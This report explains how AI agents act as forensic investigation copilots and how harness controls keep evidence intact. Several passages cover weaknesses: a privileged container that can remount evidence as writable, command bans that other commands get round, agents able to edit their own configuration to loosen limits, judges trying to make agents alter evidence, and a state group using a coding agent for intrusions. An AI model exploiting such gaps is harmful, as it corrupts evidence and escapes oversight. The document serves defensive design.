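# AI agents as investigation copilots: how human investigators direct, check and answer for multi-step tool use

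## What an investigation copilot does that a question-answering tool does not

An investigation copilot is an AI agent that plans and runs forensic tools toward a goal that a human investigator sets. The goal might be to find out how an intruder got into a company's network, or what a suspect did with a laptop in a certain week. The copilot breaks the goal into steps, runs a tool on the evidence, uses the output to pick the next tool, and ends with findings, which are factual claims put forward for the report. A question-answering tool returns one answer from material that someone has already prepared for it, and does not choose further steps. The two are easy to confuse because both can use the same language model behind the same chat window.

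Most of the experience with copilots so far comes from digital forensics. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Improving Digital Forensic Investigation* (Wickramasekara, Breitinger and Scanlon, 2024) defines the field as identifying, preserving, analysing and documenting digital data from devices such as computers, servers and phones. Most criminal cases now require this work. Laboratories have backlogs and too few skilled people, which explains much of the interest in automation.

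### The evidence and the machinery

To avoid working on the original device, a forensic examiner makes a disk image, a complete copy of everything on the drive, and analyses a working copy of that image. To show that the copy is faithful, she computes a hash, a short string of characters that a mathematical function derives from the data. Changing even one bit changes the hash, so matching hashes are strong evidence that nothing has changed. The chain of custody is the documented history of who held, copied or examined the evidence, and when.

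An examiner looks for artefacts, the traces that activity leaves on a device or in a log. One example is an entry in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Artefacts seldom record the act at issue in the case. By default, Windows does not log the files that a user copies to a USB drive, so she has to infer the copying from several records that Windows keeps for other reasons.

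A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. It produces only text, so it cannot open a disk image on its own. It gets access to evidence through tool calls, in which the model requests a named function with stated inputs, other software runs the function, and the output comes back to the model as new text. The harness is the code around the model that controls which tools it can call, records the calls and rejects invalid output. When the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, announced the results of a contest for such systems (SANS, 2026), its chief of research, Rob T. Lee, compared the model to a car's engine and the harness to its chassis.

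Many harnesses connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that lets a language model find and call outside tools. The AI company Anthropic launched it in November 2024. Before that, a developer who wanted a model to use twenty forensic programs typically had to write a separate connection for each.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes agents from other systems by a repeated loop of three steps, in which the system plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools and observes the outcome. A system without that loop is not an agent by this standard, even if it has tools and a highly capable model.

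### One question, put twice

In this constructed example, an employee, J. Marsh, resigned on Friday 13 March 2026, and her employer wants to know whether she copied files to a USB drive beforehand. An examiner has imaged her Windows laptop and checked the hash of the working copy.

Suppose first that a colleague has loaded Marsh's emails, her documents and an exported list of USB devices into a question-answering tool. The tool searches for passages close to the question, and the model uses them to reply that someone connected a SanDisk stick on 11 March and that the material contains no record of copying. The reply is correct, but the tool takes no further steps. The records that could show whether anything was copied are still inside the disk image, which the tool cannot access. An investigator who knows which artefact to try next can extract it, load it and ask again, but she has to do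 all the planning herself.

An agent with forensic tools gets the same question and the disk image. Its work might run as follows.

| Call | What the agent runs | Output | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registry history of USB storage devices | A SanDisk stick, last connected 11 March at 18:42; a company backup drive, last connected in November | Follows the stick, because the date falls two days before the resignation |
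| 2 | Registry record of drive letters | The stick had the letter E: | Looks for user activity on E: |
| 3 | Jump lists, in which Windows keeps the files that each program recently opened | Three client spreadsheets opened from E:\Clients from 18:47 on 11 March; creation time on E: 18:44, last modification in February | Looks for originals, since a file whose creation time is later than its last modification is usually a copy |
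| 4 | Master file table, the index of every file on the laptop's own disk | Three spreadsheets with the same names, sizes and modification times in Marsh's documents folder | Checks what else the stick held |
| 5 | Shellbags, in which Windows keeps the folders that a user has viewed | E:\Clients and a second folder, E:\Pricing | Tests whether an automatic backup could have made the folders |
| 6 | Event logs for the evening of 11 March | Marsh's account logged on at the laptop from 18:31; no backup job | Drafts a finding |

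The draft finding is that someone using Marsh's account copied at least three client spreadsheets to a USB stick two days before she resigned. The evidence does not establish who was using the account. Shellbags show that a Pricing folder existed but nothing about the files in it, and jump lists miss any file that nobody opened from the stick. The spreadsheets could also have come from a shared server that held the same versions. Examining the stick would answer some of these questions, and no further tool call on the laptop image can substitute for that.

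### What changes when the system picks its own steps

The investigator could not have written out the six calls beforehand. Call 4 searched for file names that only call 3 supplied, and call 6 covered an evening that only call 1 had singled out. An agent's model chooses each of these steps, which a person would have to choose when using a question-answering tool, so the person working with an agent needs a different skill. Lee reports in *Introducing Protocol SIFT* that when more than 40 students in SANS classes tried an early copilot, about two-thirds reached findings meaningfully sooner. The other third struggled. They had typed the same commands for a decade or more and found it harder to put into words what they were investigating.

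The two systems also differ in what they can read and change. The question-answering tool in the example reads a prepared index, and the worst it can do to the case is give a wrong answer. An agent runs programs on the evidence, so unless the harness prevents it, the agent could write to the working copy or open a folder of medical letters that the employer has no authority to read. If an outside company hosts the model, the output of every call is also sent to that company.

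Early errors are harder to see in an agent's work because later steps can appear to confirm them. Suppose the agent had misread the output of call 2 and followed the drive letter of the company's backup drive. Jump lists might well have shown client spreadsheets there too, and the master file table would have listed originals with the same names, sizes and modification times, since a backup is a copy. Each call would have worked, and the result would have been an accusation based on a routine backup. Only the dates, which would have been in November instead of March, would have revealed the mistake. Reid and colleagues observe that agents do best in software engineering, where a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. They warn that in long plans with nothing to check them against, early errors compound over every later step. Much forensic inference lacks such checks, and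 an agent that attributes a drive letter to the wrong device gets no error message.

Two runs on the same evidence may also take different paths. A language model usually picks each next piece of text with some element of chance, so one run may start with the registry and another with the shellbags. The agent chooses its later steps based on those first outputs, so the later steps differ too. A second run on Marsh's laptop might find the Pricing folder early, spend its effort there and never parse the jump lists. *mulder*, the developers' own page for the Mulder copilot introduced at the end of this section, reports that in three runs of one model with the same evidence, prompts and tools, the share of known facts for which the model found at least related evidence ranged from 75 to 90 per cent. *Streamlining security investigations with agents*, by the security team at the messaging company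 Slack, describes a separate critic agent that scores the credibility of other agents' findings, partly to reduce variability in how they interpret evidence.

An investigator who judges a copilot's work therefore has to judge a chain of steps. The copilot could give the same answer, "Yes, she copied files", after the six calls in the table or after the mix-up with the backup drive. To tell which happened, the investigator needs the calls, their outputs and the reason for each next step.

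### Strategic control

Strategic control means the investigator makes five decisions: the question, the permitted scope, the rival explanations to test, when to stop, and the conclusion. In the Marsh case, "Did she copy files to a USB drive?" is a question about artefacts, but "Did she steal trade secrets?" could lead the model to answer a legal question. The scope might be limited to this laptop and the three weeks before the resignation, with private email excluded. The agent tested one rival explanation, an automatic backup. A person who knows the company would add that staff often take files home with permission, or that a colleague knew Marsh's password. Stopping after six calls is reasonable if the employer only wants to decide whether to ask for the drive back, but much too early if it plans to sue. The investigator decides the conclusion because the agent's finding is a draft until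 someone adopts it.

Approving tool calls is separate from making the five decisions. A harness can include checkpoints, where the copilot must stop until a person or a fixed test lets it continue, and some operators set one before each call. An investigator who approved six calls in the Marsh case would have agreed to parse six harmless artefacts without ever having to consider whether Marsh had permission to copy the files. She could also make all five decisions without approving any calls, by setting the question, scope and rival explanations at the start and deciding at the end whether the evidence is sufficient.

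A recent hacking campaign illustrates how a few human decisions can direct a lot of machine work. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's account, as Lee relays it, the agent carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own. The human operators stepped in at four to six decision points per intrusion, directing the campaign without reading every command.

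An investigator with strategic control can make all five decisions well and still sign a report that rests on the wrong drive letter, so somebody also has to check the findings against the evidence.

### From pasted search results to agents

Forensic researchers called language models copilots before the models could run anything themselves. In June 2023, Henseler and van Beek's *ChatGPT as a Copilot for Investigating Digital Evidence* described tests of ChatGPT with Hansken, the platform the Netherlands Forensic Institute uses to search data from seized devices. They pasted in parts of the Hansken manual, its data model and some sample queries, then described in plain language the searches they wanted. One early query lacked a required prefix, but after they pointed this out, ChatGPT wrote one that ran and returned valid results. Next they copied in twelve chat conversations by hand, one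 at a time because all twelve together exceeded the model's capacity. Finally, they copied in browser history, chats and photo locations from a fictitious drugs case.

ChatGPT linked a suspect's searches to his messages by topic and date, which impressed Henseler and van Beek. It was still a question-answering tool, because a person selected each piece of evidence, pasted it in and thought of the next question. Its last answer also did not link its claims to specific entries in the suspect's browser history, a gap that later systems had to close. The answer mentioned searches about buying a burner phone and about money-laundering techniques, neither of which appears in ChatGPT's earlier summary of the same history. Henseler and van Beek judged the answer accurate, but they print only three of the fifty entries, so a reader of the paper cannot check.

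Scanlon, Breitinger and colleagues (2023) were more skeptical. They found many forensic uses of ChatGPT unsuitable, either because the examiner would have to upload evidence to an outside service or because only someone who already knew the subject could spot the mistakes. They thought it could be a helpful supporting tool for users with that knowledge.

In *Unraveling Digital Mysteries* (October 2023), Henseler explained that a "copilot" should aid forensic experts, not replace them, and that Microsoft had made the term familiar with its own products. He proposed retrieval-augmented generation as the next step, in which software searches the case data and passes the relevant pieces to the model, so the investigator doesn't have to paste them in. The investigator still gets an answer and has to decide what to do with it.

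The move to agents began with a proposal. *A Framework for Integrated Digital Forensic Investigation Employing AutoGen AI Agents* (Wickramasekara and Scanlon, 2024) describes a design with four cooperating agents. One splits the investigator's request into subtasks, a second manages the exchange between the agents, a third writes and runs code, and the last drafts the report. Wickramasekara and Scanlon named the risks as inaccurate information, hallucination (invented facts in the model's output) and legal barriers. The whole design also depends on how precisely people word the instructions.

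Working systems reached practitioners in 2026, with SANS's Protocol SIFT and commercial launches by the forensic software companies Cellebrite (Genesis) and Exterro. Similar agents help investigate public online sources, financial transactions and images. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a July survey of agents and retrieval systems whose output could in principle support an investigation, found none designed for legal admissibility.

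### Protocol SIFT and its fourteen minutes

Lee built the SIFT Workstation in 2007 so that analysts would have one consistent set of forensic tools. It is free, and people download it about 60,000 times a year. Protocol SIFT adds Claude Code to the workstation's command line and connects it to more than 200 of those tools through MCP. Lee introduced it as a working integration, not a finished product.

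Lee describes a typical job in which an analyst asks the system to scan a memory image, a copy of a computer's working memory, for hidden processes and suspicious connections. The agent runs two programs that list processes in different ways. One reads the operating system's own list, and the other searches the memory for traces of any process. If a process appears only in the second program's results, that is a classic sign that it is being hidden. The agent then looks for network connections from that process, finds one to an outside address, searches the process for injected code and extracts the code for analysis. When a tool fails, the agent takes the error message as input and tries another approach, until it succeeds or reports what is blocking it.

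The main safeguard is a division of labour. The model directs the work and interprets the output, while conventional forensic programs, which give the same output for the same input, produce the evidence. Lee's rules forbid the model to summarise raw data directly. He admits that this reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate it, and that the model sometimes guesses when a format is unfamiliar. The article nevertheless opens with a promise of "court-admissible evidence". But in a separate formal statement, SANS calls Protocol SIFT experimental, not validated for forensic soundness and not admissible in court, and adds that the investigator always does the validation, interpretation and reporting. Anyone who has to rely on the tool should go by the formal statement.

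Protocol SIFT became widely known through a demonstration at the 2026 RSA Conference, a large security industry event. Lee typed "Find Evil!" and pointed the agent at a compromised system. After 14 minutes and 27 seconds, it returned what SANS calls a complete forensic analysis of the C drive. The session description lists a timeline, memory analysis and malware sweeps among the results.

SANS has given three estimates of how long the work in this demonstration usually takes a person. On the contest's results page, *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone*, SANS writes that it "traditionally consumes an analyst's day". The SANS keynote page gives three days, and in the August press release Lee gives a week or longer. With eight-hour days and a five-day week, the agent would be about 33, 100 or 166 times as fast. Because the baseline varies fivefold, the multiple is too uncertain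 to quote. SANS does not mention timing an analyst on the same disk.

The fourteen minutes were timed, but they end when the agent's report appears, before anyone has checked it. For the memory job, where his account includes the analyst's review, Lee claims a much smaller gain, from 90 minutes to 12, or seven and a half times. He does not explain how he measured it. An online digest of another talk by Lee (2026), *SIFT*, gives the same 14 minutes and 27 seconds and credits the agent with full accuracy on a system that Lee had compromised himself. If this second-hand account is right, the demonstration shows that an agent can work quickly through one machine on which the presenter already knew the answers, but it does not establish a general rate for casework.

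Mulder, an open-source copilot, won Find Evil!, the contest that SANS held after the demonstration. Its builder, Caleb Evans, is an AI and machine-learning engineer who had no security background when he began. Mulder is a harness, so its user supplies access to a language model, from Anthropic or another provider. It takes a folder of evidence such as disk images, memory captures, network recordings and event logs, and works through it in five phases, from cataloguing the files to writing the report. The model can call more than 140 forensic operations through MCP, covering every type of artefact in the Marsh example. The software records each call in an audit log that it can only add to. In its best-known investigation, Mulder worked on 11 computer systems and 120 gigabytes of evidence. SANS reports 773 tool calls for this case, while the project's page, *mulder*, lists 1,508 over 336 minutes,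 an average of one every 13 seconds. Neither source explains the difference, though two separate runs would account for it.

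## Deciding which steps to hand over

Mulder makes one tool call every 13 seconds, which is too fast for any investigator to decide on each call. She has to settle beforehand which kinds of step the copilot may take alone, which they will share and which she will take herself. Forensic practitioners have proposed two schemes for dividing the work, and researchers at the University of Washington have proposed a scale for AI agents in general.

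### Sorting by phase

The SANS Institute publishes a digital forensics framework that labels each of six phases as AI recommended, AI optional or AI never: identification, collection and preservation, triage, examination and analysis, validation, and reporting. The framework follows the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes best-practice guides for forensic laboratories. Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, September 02 2026* (2026) lists it as DF+AI, for trained examiners, alongside IR+AI, a companion for incident response.

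Heather Barnhart, the lead author, heads the forensics curriculum at SANS and has been an examiner for 24 years, almost seven of them at Cellebrite. Her first draft labelled nearly every phase "AI never". Colleagues told her that people who followed it would fall behind, so she relaxed the label for some phases. In the Digital Forensics Now podcast episode *The AI Investigative Framework Interview with Heather Barnhart* (2026), she confirms that the label is "recommended" for triage and "never" for validation. For the other four phases, she explains what she would and would not allow.

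In identification, where the examiner works out what might hold evidence, Barnhart accepts AI suggestions based on data already in hand. If a laptop's records show a USB stick or a Google Drive account, AI can point to it. It should not guess at devices that don't appear in the data, and the examiner still has to check that they have legal authority to look. Barnhart is stricter about collection, where she says AI should "absolutely not" fetch the evidence. As she recalls, the framework's entry for this phase refers to conventional automation, such as software that compares hashes. She adds that a well-trained organisation might be able to automate some of the same work with a language model.

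Triage is a quick first pass to decide what deserves a closer look, which Barnhart compares to finding a thread to pull. When she investigated misuse of government computers, she would walk into a lounge with 40 laptops knowing only that the suspect had used one of them. A fast scan for visits to a particular website would have shown her where to start. Her interviewers objected that a mistake at this point misdirects the whole case. She replied that the label is only "recommended", never "highly recommended", and that triage works only if the data exist and an experienced person asks the question. By her account, the data in the Idaho student murders showed no connection to the victims, and an AI might have treated that as evidence of innocence.

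Barnhart also wanted to label examination and analysis "never". Her two main co-authors objected because some laboratories do their triage during this phase and examiners already use imperfect software to sort images by content. Their agreed version lets AI contribute but requires a human to validate all its conclusions, so the label is presumably "optional". For reporting, Barnhart accepts AI help compiling the examiner's own material. The examiner must document what AI did, and Barnhart would include the tool versions and the prompt behind each result so that others can try to reproduce it.

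Barnhart insists that validation should never be handed over, and a case about a house fire illustrates why. Federal investigators believed that a woman had written her children's obituary in a note eight months before the fire. Two leading forensic tools displayed the obituary beside a creation date that fitted this theory. Barnhart created her own note, tested how its dates behaved, and concluded that the original could have started as a grocery list, with the obituary added later. She has also seen three vendors' tools agree because they all read the same data, which did not mean what it seemed to mean. For the same reason, she does not accept agreement among several language models as validation.

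She also never hands over attribution, meaning deciding whether a particular person did something. She has adopted a colleague's rule of thumb not to use AI for anything you cannot undo.

### Sorting by what happens to the data

Sleuth Kit Labs, which sells forensic tools, sorts the work differently. In Sleuth Kit Labs' *SANS vs SKL DFIR AI Frameworks*, the company divides an investigation into nine operations on data:

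- collect: copy data from a device
- parse: convert the data to a more useful format
- normalise: translate a record into what it means, for example a Windows Prefetch file into "this program ran"
- enrich: add context, such as a lookup or a summary
- score: judge whether an item matters to the case
- display or publish: present the results
- query: find items that meet given criteria
- co-pilot: answer the investigator's questions in a chat window
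- validate: double-check findings and conclusions

The company's "co-pilot" is a question-answering tool under this report's definitions. For each operation, the company considers whether AI adds anything and how much a human then has to check. It agrees with SANS that AI belongs in triage, but it divides triage into five operations, each needing its own level of checking.

The Marsh case shows how the checks can differ. Suppose a copilot triages Marsh's laptop. If it parses the jump lists, the examiner can compare a few entries with the raw data or run a second parser. If it normalises a pair of dates into "file copied", a second parser won't help, because the dates are right and the question is what else could have produced them. If it enriches the browser history by marking a web address as a file-sharing service, the examiner has to check the source of that label. If it scores folders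 by relevance, she should open some that it ranked low, because the results won't show her which relevant folders it missed. If it queries the disk for client names, she needs to know which spellings it tried and whether it searched deleted files. An examiner who checked only the parsing could truthfully say she had validated the triage and still miss errors in the other four steps.

Sleuth Kit Labs describes one such error. An entrant in a challenge for AI in forensics used a model to work out the unknown format of a drone's data, and the model parsed the data incorrectly. The company got a correct result after giving Claude more data.

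Sleuth Kit Labs has begun to build the scheme into its own products. Its first AI releases gave the model read-only access. Version 3.18 of its Cyber Triage tool lets the model write to the case, but only for enrichment and scoring, and marks each such entry "[AI]". But as of that post, the company had not formally documented the scheme, so investigators have to work out most of the checks themselves.

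### How much the copilot does alone

Neither scheme specifies how often the copilot should involve the investigator while it works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement, and names five levels after the user's role. The right-hand column applies the levels to the Marsh case.

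| Level | User's role | How the agent might work |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The examiner plans. The agent parses a file or summarises an output when she asks. |
| L2 | Collaborator | They share a plan that she can edit. She takes the jump lists, the agent takes the event logs, and she can take over its work at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks her what only she knows, such as whether staff may take files home. She can pause it and request changes. |
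| L4 | Approver | The agent stops only when something blocks it, or before actions that she listed in advance, such as opening private email. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent runs through to the report. She can read its log and switch it off. |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels for rating companies' own agents, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The level names can mislead because different scales use them differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a competing scale by Morris and colleagues in which the "consultant" is the AI and acts only when a human calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the human and the agent leads. A laboratory policy that permits "consultant level" use therefore has to name the scale.

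The word "copilot" can mislead in a similar way. Feng and colleagues find it apt for L1, where products such as Microsoft Copilot wait in the background until the user wants something. An investigation copilot chooses its own next step, which puts it at L3 or L4 in normal use. Lee's demonstration of Protocol SIFT was at least L4, since SANS mentions no input from him between "Find Evil!" and the finished analysis. Feng and colleagues also consider L1 well suited to high-stakes work that demands expertise and where the user's absence could cause legal problems. Much of forensics fits that description, so their advice, taken literally, would rule out investigation copilots for serious cases. But an investigator can get most of L1's protection by setting the level separately for each step.

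### Eight steps of the Marsh case

In the table below, the labels for triage, validation and attribution are Barnhart's, and the other SANS entries follow her account of each phase. The checks and levels are judgements based on the definitions, which neither Sleuth Kit Labs nor Feng and colleagues have applied to a case like this one.

| Step | SANS framework | Sleuth Kit Labs: operation and check | Highest suitable level |
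|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggest other sources, such as the USB stick | Identification: AI may suggest | Query: does a record on the laptop show the link? | L3 |
| 2. Image the laptop | Collection: conventional automation | Collect: do the hashes match? | L1 |
| 3. Rank folders for a first look | Triage: recommended | Score: do low-ranked folders hold anything relevant? | L4 |
| 4. Decode a file-syncing program's log in an undocumented format | Examination: allowed if a human validates | Parse: does the decoder work on a log with known contents? | L2 |
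| 5. Read the dates on drive E: as "copied at 18:44" | Examination: allowed if a human validates | Normalise: what else produces these dates? | L2 |
| 6. Rule out an automatic backup | Validation: never | Validate: would a backup have left a record, and do the logs go back far enough? | L1 |
| 7. Decide whether Marsh made the copies | Attribution: never | No matching operation | L1 |
| 8. Draft the report | Reporting: document what AI did | Publish: does each claim match a tool's output? | L2 |

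The schemes differ most clearly on step 4. Under the SANS framework, the label is "recommended" if the examiner finds the strange log during triage, but the rule is stricter if she finds it a day later during examination, even though the risk is the same. The Sleuth Kit Labs scheme is the better guide here, because a format that no established program can read needs the same test whenever it is found.

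The word "never" is ambiguous at step 6. In the six-call investigation of Marsh's laptop, the agent searched the event logs for a backup job. A strict reading of the SANS framework would forbid this because the search tests a finding. Sleuth Kit Labs lists validation as another operation to consider and doesn't rule out using AI for it. A workable reading would let the copilot collect the log entries as part of the examination, while the examiner judges whether they rule out a backup. She would have to ask whether the backup software writes to that log at all, a question the agent may never have raised.

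SANS is slightly inconsistent about step 5. Its framework lets AI draw conclusions during examination if a human validates them, but the SANS Institute's formal statement on Protocol SIFT reserves all interpretation for the investigator. Only the framework's rule is workable for a copilot, because inferring a copy from two dates is already interpretation, and a copilot must make such inferences provisionally to choose which artefact to examine next.

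Step 2 shows a limit of the autonomy scale. An imaging program runs unattended for hours, which sounds like high autonomy, but it is among the safest software in the laboratory because it can do only one thing. Feng and colleagues deal with this by separating autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on the tools available. Their example is an agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator. The autonomy level for a step therefore means little without a list of the tools the copilot can use there.

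Ranking folders suits L4 because it involves many small, low-stakes decisions. Feng and colleagues warn that users at this level may disengage and approve requests without thinking. In triage, the danger is greater for folders that never reach the examiner, because she gets no request to approve, so the check on step 3 starts at the bottom of the list.

### What the ratings rest on

None of the three schemes rests on measured error rates. Barnhart and her colleagues based their labels on argument and decades of casework. Barnhart does not use AI in forensic investigations, and had only recently begun to try it on practice data she had created. Her experience is good evidence of how digital traces mislead people, but it cannot show how often a copilot goes wrong in each phase. Sleuth Kit Labs supports its scheme with its product work and the drone example, and Feng and colleagues support theirs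 with a conceptual argument.

Even the most favourable label is open to doubt. *From Alert to Evidence* (Blackard, 2026), published by GIAC, the certification body affiliated with SANS, describes the usefulness of language models in forensics and incident triage as still uncertain. The SANS Institute admits in a press release, *Two Words That Changed Cybersecurity* (2026), that Protocol SIFT "hallucinates more than the team would like", but gives no rate.

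Practitioners roughly agree on which steps to hand over to AI. In a session at DFRWS USA 2026, a digital forensics conference, Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) listed generating leads, classifying documents and helping with code among the useful jobs for AI. Their example of a decision it should not drive was whether an image or video depicts a child. Barnhart's co-authors had used image sorting as an argument for allowing AI into the examination. The two positions are compatible if software may prioritize likely images for review and a person decides what they show.

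A laboratory could replace some of this judgement with data. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a task alone. If it misses a set accuracy threshold, a user starts to help, at first only by approving or rejecting actions, then by giving advice, with more involvement at each lower level. The agent's level is the one at which it meets the threshold with the least help. A laboratory could run this evaluation for each step in the table, using old cases with known facts. Each step would take up to five rounds, and the laboratory would need to test again whenever it adopted a new model or tool. Nobody appears to have done this for forensic work.

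### Whether "never" can last

Magnet Forensics' *We're holding AI to a standard to which we've never held humans* argues against strict limits. Magnet, which sells forensic software, points out that human investigators are inconsistent too, and that courts ask them about their training only in general terms but ask about an AI's source code and training data. This is a fair objection to banning AI simply because it makes mistakes. It does not show that AI makes fewer mistakes than human investigators, and Magnet does not propose replacing human judgement.

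Whether a step should stay off limits to AI as models improve depends on why it was ruled out. If the reason is that models misread artefacts, the ban should end once a good test shows that they no longer do. Barnhart concedes that she may one day be proven wrong about validation. Her fire case gives a second reason for the ban, which is that the evidence may not contain the information needed to interpret a date. A more capable model with only the seized device would have the same problem. A model with access to a test device could in principle run Barnhart's experiment itself, which would make a blanket ban on AI in validation hard to defend. The examiner would still need some check that does not share the copilot's assumptions.

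Attribution is different because Barnhart's main reason there is responsibility. She ended her talk at the RSA Conference by reminding examiners that their name is on the report, not the AI's. Examiners have to answer for an accusation however accurate the AI becomes. Feng and colleagues' argument supports her, since they treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A laboratory can therefore keep attribution at L1 indefinitely without claiming that better models would do it badly. The drawback is that a person may sometimes overrule a correct result. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that when information is too complex for users to follow, their involvement can make the outcome worse.

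Barnhart's rule about irreversible steps is the easiest of these limits to apply today, and it doesn't depend on how good the model is. In TechRadar's *Where to draw the line on AI*, she advises organisations to begin with low-risk uses whose outputs they can easily review or reverse. An examiner can rerun a faulty parse in minutes if the copilot worked on a copy, but can't restore an original that it has altered or take back a client's medical letters once it has sent them to an outside company's model. The same tool call can be reversible or irreversible, depending on what the copilot can write to and where its outputs go.

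## Setting up the tools so that evidence stays intact and every action is recorded

Before the copilot makes its first tool call, the examiner sets five technical limits: read-only evidence, tools with fixed inputs, one folder for new files, no network access, and a log that accepts only new entries. Software outside the model enforces these limits, so they hold whatever the model outputs.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

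Setting the operating system to refuse all writes to the evidence folder protects evidence more reliably than an instruction in the model's prompt, such as "never modify the evidence." The instruction is easier to add, and a capable model will usually follow it. But the model reads it alongside hours of tool output, and the instruction cannot stop a tool call that breaks the rule. When the operating system refuses writes, that call returns an error and the evidence stays unchanged.

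Mulder runs its agents with Claude Code. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces the permission rules itself rather than relying on the model to follow them. Instructions in a prompt influence what Claude tries to do, but they don't change what Claude Code allows. Prompts are still useful for preferences that code can't easily test, such as "look for innocent explanations first".

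Judges in the Find Evil! contest tried to make the entries alter evidence. Almost all 123 entries blocked these attempts, and SANS credits protections written in code rather than in instructions.

### Read-only evidence, hashed before and after

Mounting a disk or folder makes its contents available to programs at a set location. If the examiner mounts the evidence read-only, the operating system rejects any attempt to change, rename or delete a file there. This guards against accidents as well as bad decisions by the model. For example, many browsers and phone apps keep their records in SQLite databases. Opening and closing one of these databases with ordinary software can merge recent changes into the main file, which may destroy older versions of a record.

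Mulder can run in a container, a package that keeps software apart from the rest of the computer. The start command in *mulder* mounts the evidence folder read-only, but it also runs the container in "privileged" mode. This mode gives administrator-level software inside the container broad powers over the host machine, including the power to remount a folder as writable. The read-only protection therefore depends partly on the model having no command line where it could try this. Mulder can also run without a container, but the instructions for that installation don't include a read-only mount, so the examiner has to set one up. In both cases she should supply a working copy of the evidence. For stronger protection, she can keep the copy on a drive behind a hardware write blocker, a device that lets read commands through and stops write commands.

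She should also hash the working copy before and after the run. The first hash shows that the copilot started from a faithful copy, and the second shows whether the copy changed during the run. If it did, she can discard the results and start again from a fresh copy, though the hashes won't show which call caused the change. Mulder's reports include hashes of the evidence, but she should compute her own with a separate program so that the check doesn't depend on the software she is checking.

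The main drawback is time. At 150 megabytes per second, a plausible speed for a hard disk, hashing the 120 gigabytes in Mulder's best-known investigation takes about 13 minutes, and she has to do it twice. Some forensic programs also fail on read-only evidence because they are designed to save temporary files beside their input.

### Typed tools in place of a command line

On a command line, or shell, the model writes a line of text and the computer runs it. One line can read a file, delete another and send a third to a website. It can also do harm by accident. For example, if the model saves a list of the files on Marsh's laptop under the disk image's filename, and the image is writable, the list replaces the image.

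A typed tool accepts only named inputs of declared kinds, such as a file path, a number or a date. A tool for reading jump lists might take the location of the image and the name of a user account. If it has no input for an output file or a second command, the model cannot supply either one by mistake. The harness rejects a call with the wrong kind of input before any forensic program runs.

Mulder builds its typed operations on more than 35 open-source forensic programs. One of these is Volatility, which analyses memory images, and Mulder includes 14 of its plugins. Mulder also switches off all of Claude Code's built-in tools, including those that run shell commands, read, search and edit files, and fetch web pages.

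According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the built-in file tools and the shell are separate ways to reach the same files, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other. If Mulder had switched off only the shell and left the built-in file reader on, the model could have opened evidence without creating an entry in Mulder's audit log.

According to Anthropic, a rule that denies a whole tool hides it from the model, while a rule against one command leaves the tool available and blocks only matching calls. If an examiner bans only the usual delete command, the model can still delete or overwrite files with other commands.

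Typed tools limit what the copilot can investigate. If Marsh's laptop holds a file-syncing log in an undocumented format, a copilot without a shell can't write a decoder for it. It has to report the gap and wait for a person to add an operation. Mulder's set of operations has grown quickly, from more than 80 in the April 2026 version to more than 140 now, but someone had to build each one.

According to SANS, the model in Camel, which came third in Find Evil!, instead writes forensic code with a typed toolkit and runs it in a sandbox, closed off from the rest of the machine. An agent like this could try to decode the strange log, but every program it writes is new, untested forensic software, so the examiner has to check the code as well as the result. Fixed operations are better for routine artefacts because a laboratory can test each one once and reuse it.

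### One folder for everything the copilot writes

A copilot needs somewhere to save its files when it unpacks archives, recovers deleted files, builds a searchable index and drafts a report. The examiner can give it a folder for the case and deny it write access everywhere else. This keeps it from mixing up two cases, overwriting an earlier report or changing the settings that restrict it.

Mulder's container command connects two folders on the examiner's machine to the container, a read-only evidence folder and a case folder for databases and reports. The April version in *mulder* also connected the user's own Claude Code folder, which holds configuration and session data, and left it writable. The current command leaves that folder out, which is an improvement because an agent that can edit its own configuration may be able to loosen its limits for the next session.

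The case folder can grow large because unpacked archives and the index duplicate much of the evidence. These copies are as sensitive as the originals. If Mulder indexes a folder of medical letters, their text stays in the case database even after the examiner deletes the disk image. The examiner has to store, restrict access to and eventually delete the case folder as carefully as the image.

### No network access, and the question of where the model runs

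A copilot with network access could send case data to an outside server. It could also visit a web address it finds in the evidence, which might alert whoever runs the site. Cutting off the network prevents both and stops programs from downloading updates halfway through a case.

In exchange, the copilot can't look up an unfamiliar file format or ask an online service whether a file is known malware, so the examiner has to fetch reference material beforehand. Mulder has a setup command that downloads about 2.2 gigabytes of detection rules, signatures and helper programs in fixed versions. Fixed versions make it easier to repeat an investigation, but the signatures become outdated, and the examiner has to run the setup for a newer release to update them.

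If an outside company hosts the model, the harness sends it every tool output, so *mulder*'s description of an agent that never reaches the network is true only of the agent's tools. The container command doesn't restrict network traffic, so the agent's isolation depends on its lack of network tools. An examiner can add a firewall rule that allows connections only to the model provider. This rule would be part of what a UT Austin lecture on agent permissions calls the boundary, the file and network limits that the operating system enforces even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

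To keep all case data in the building, the laboratory has to run the model itself. *CHARLIE* (Carneiro, Meirelles and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this at the Forensic Institute of the Civil Police in Brazil's Federal District. The system uses Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. The institute runs the model on four Nvidia A40 graphics processors and keeps the search index and all stored results on its own machines. The system sends nothing outside.

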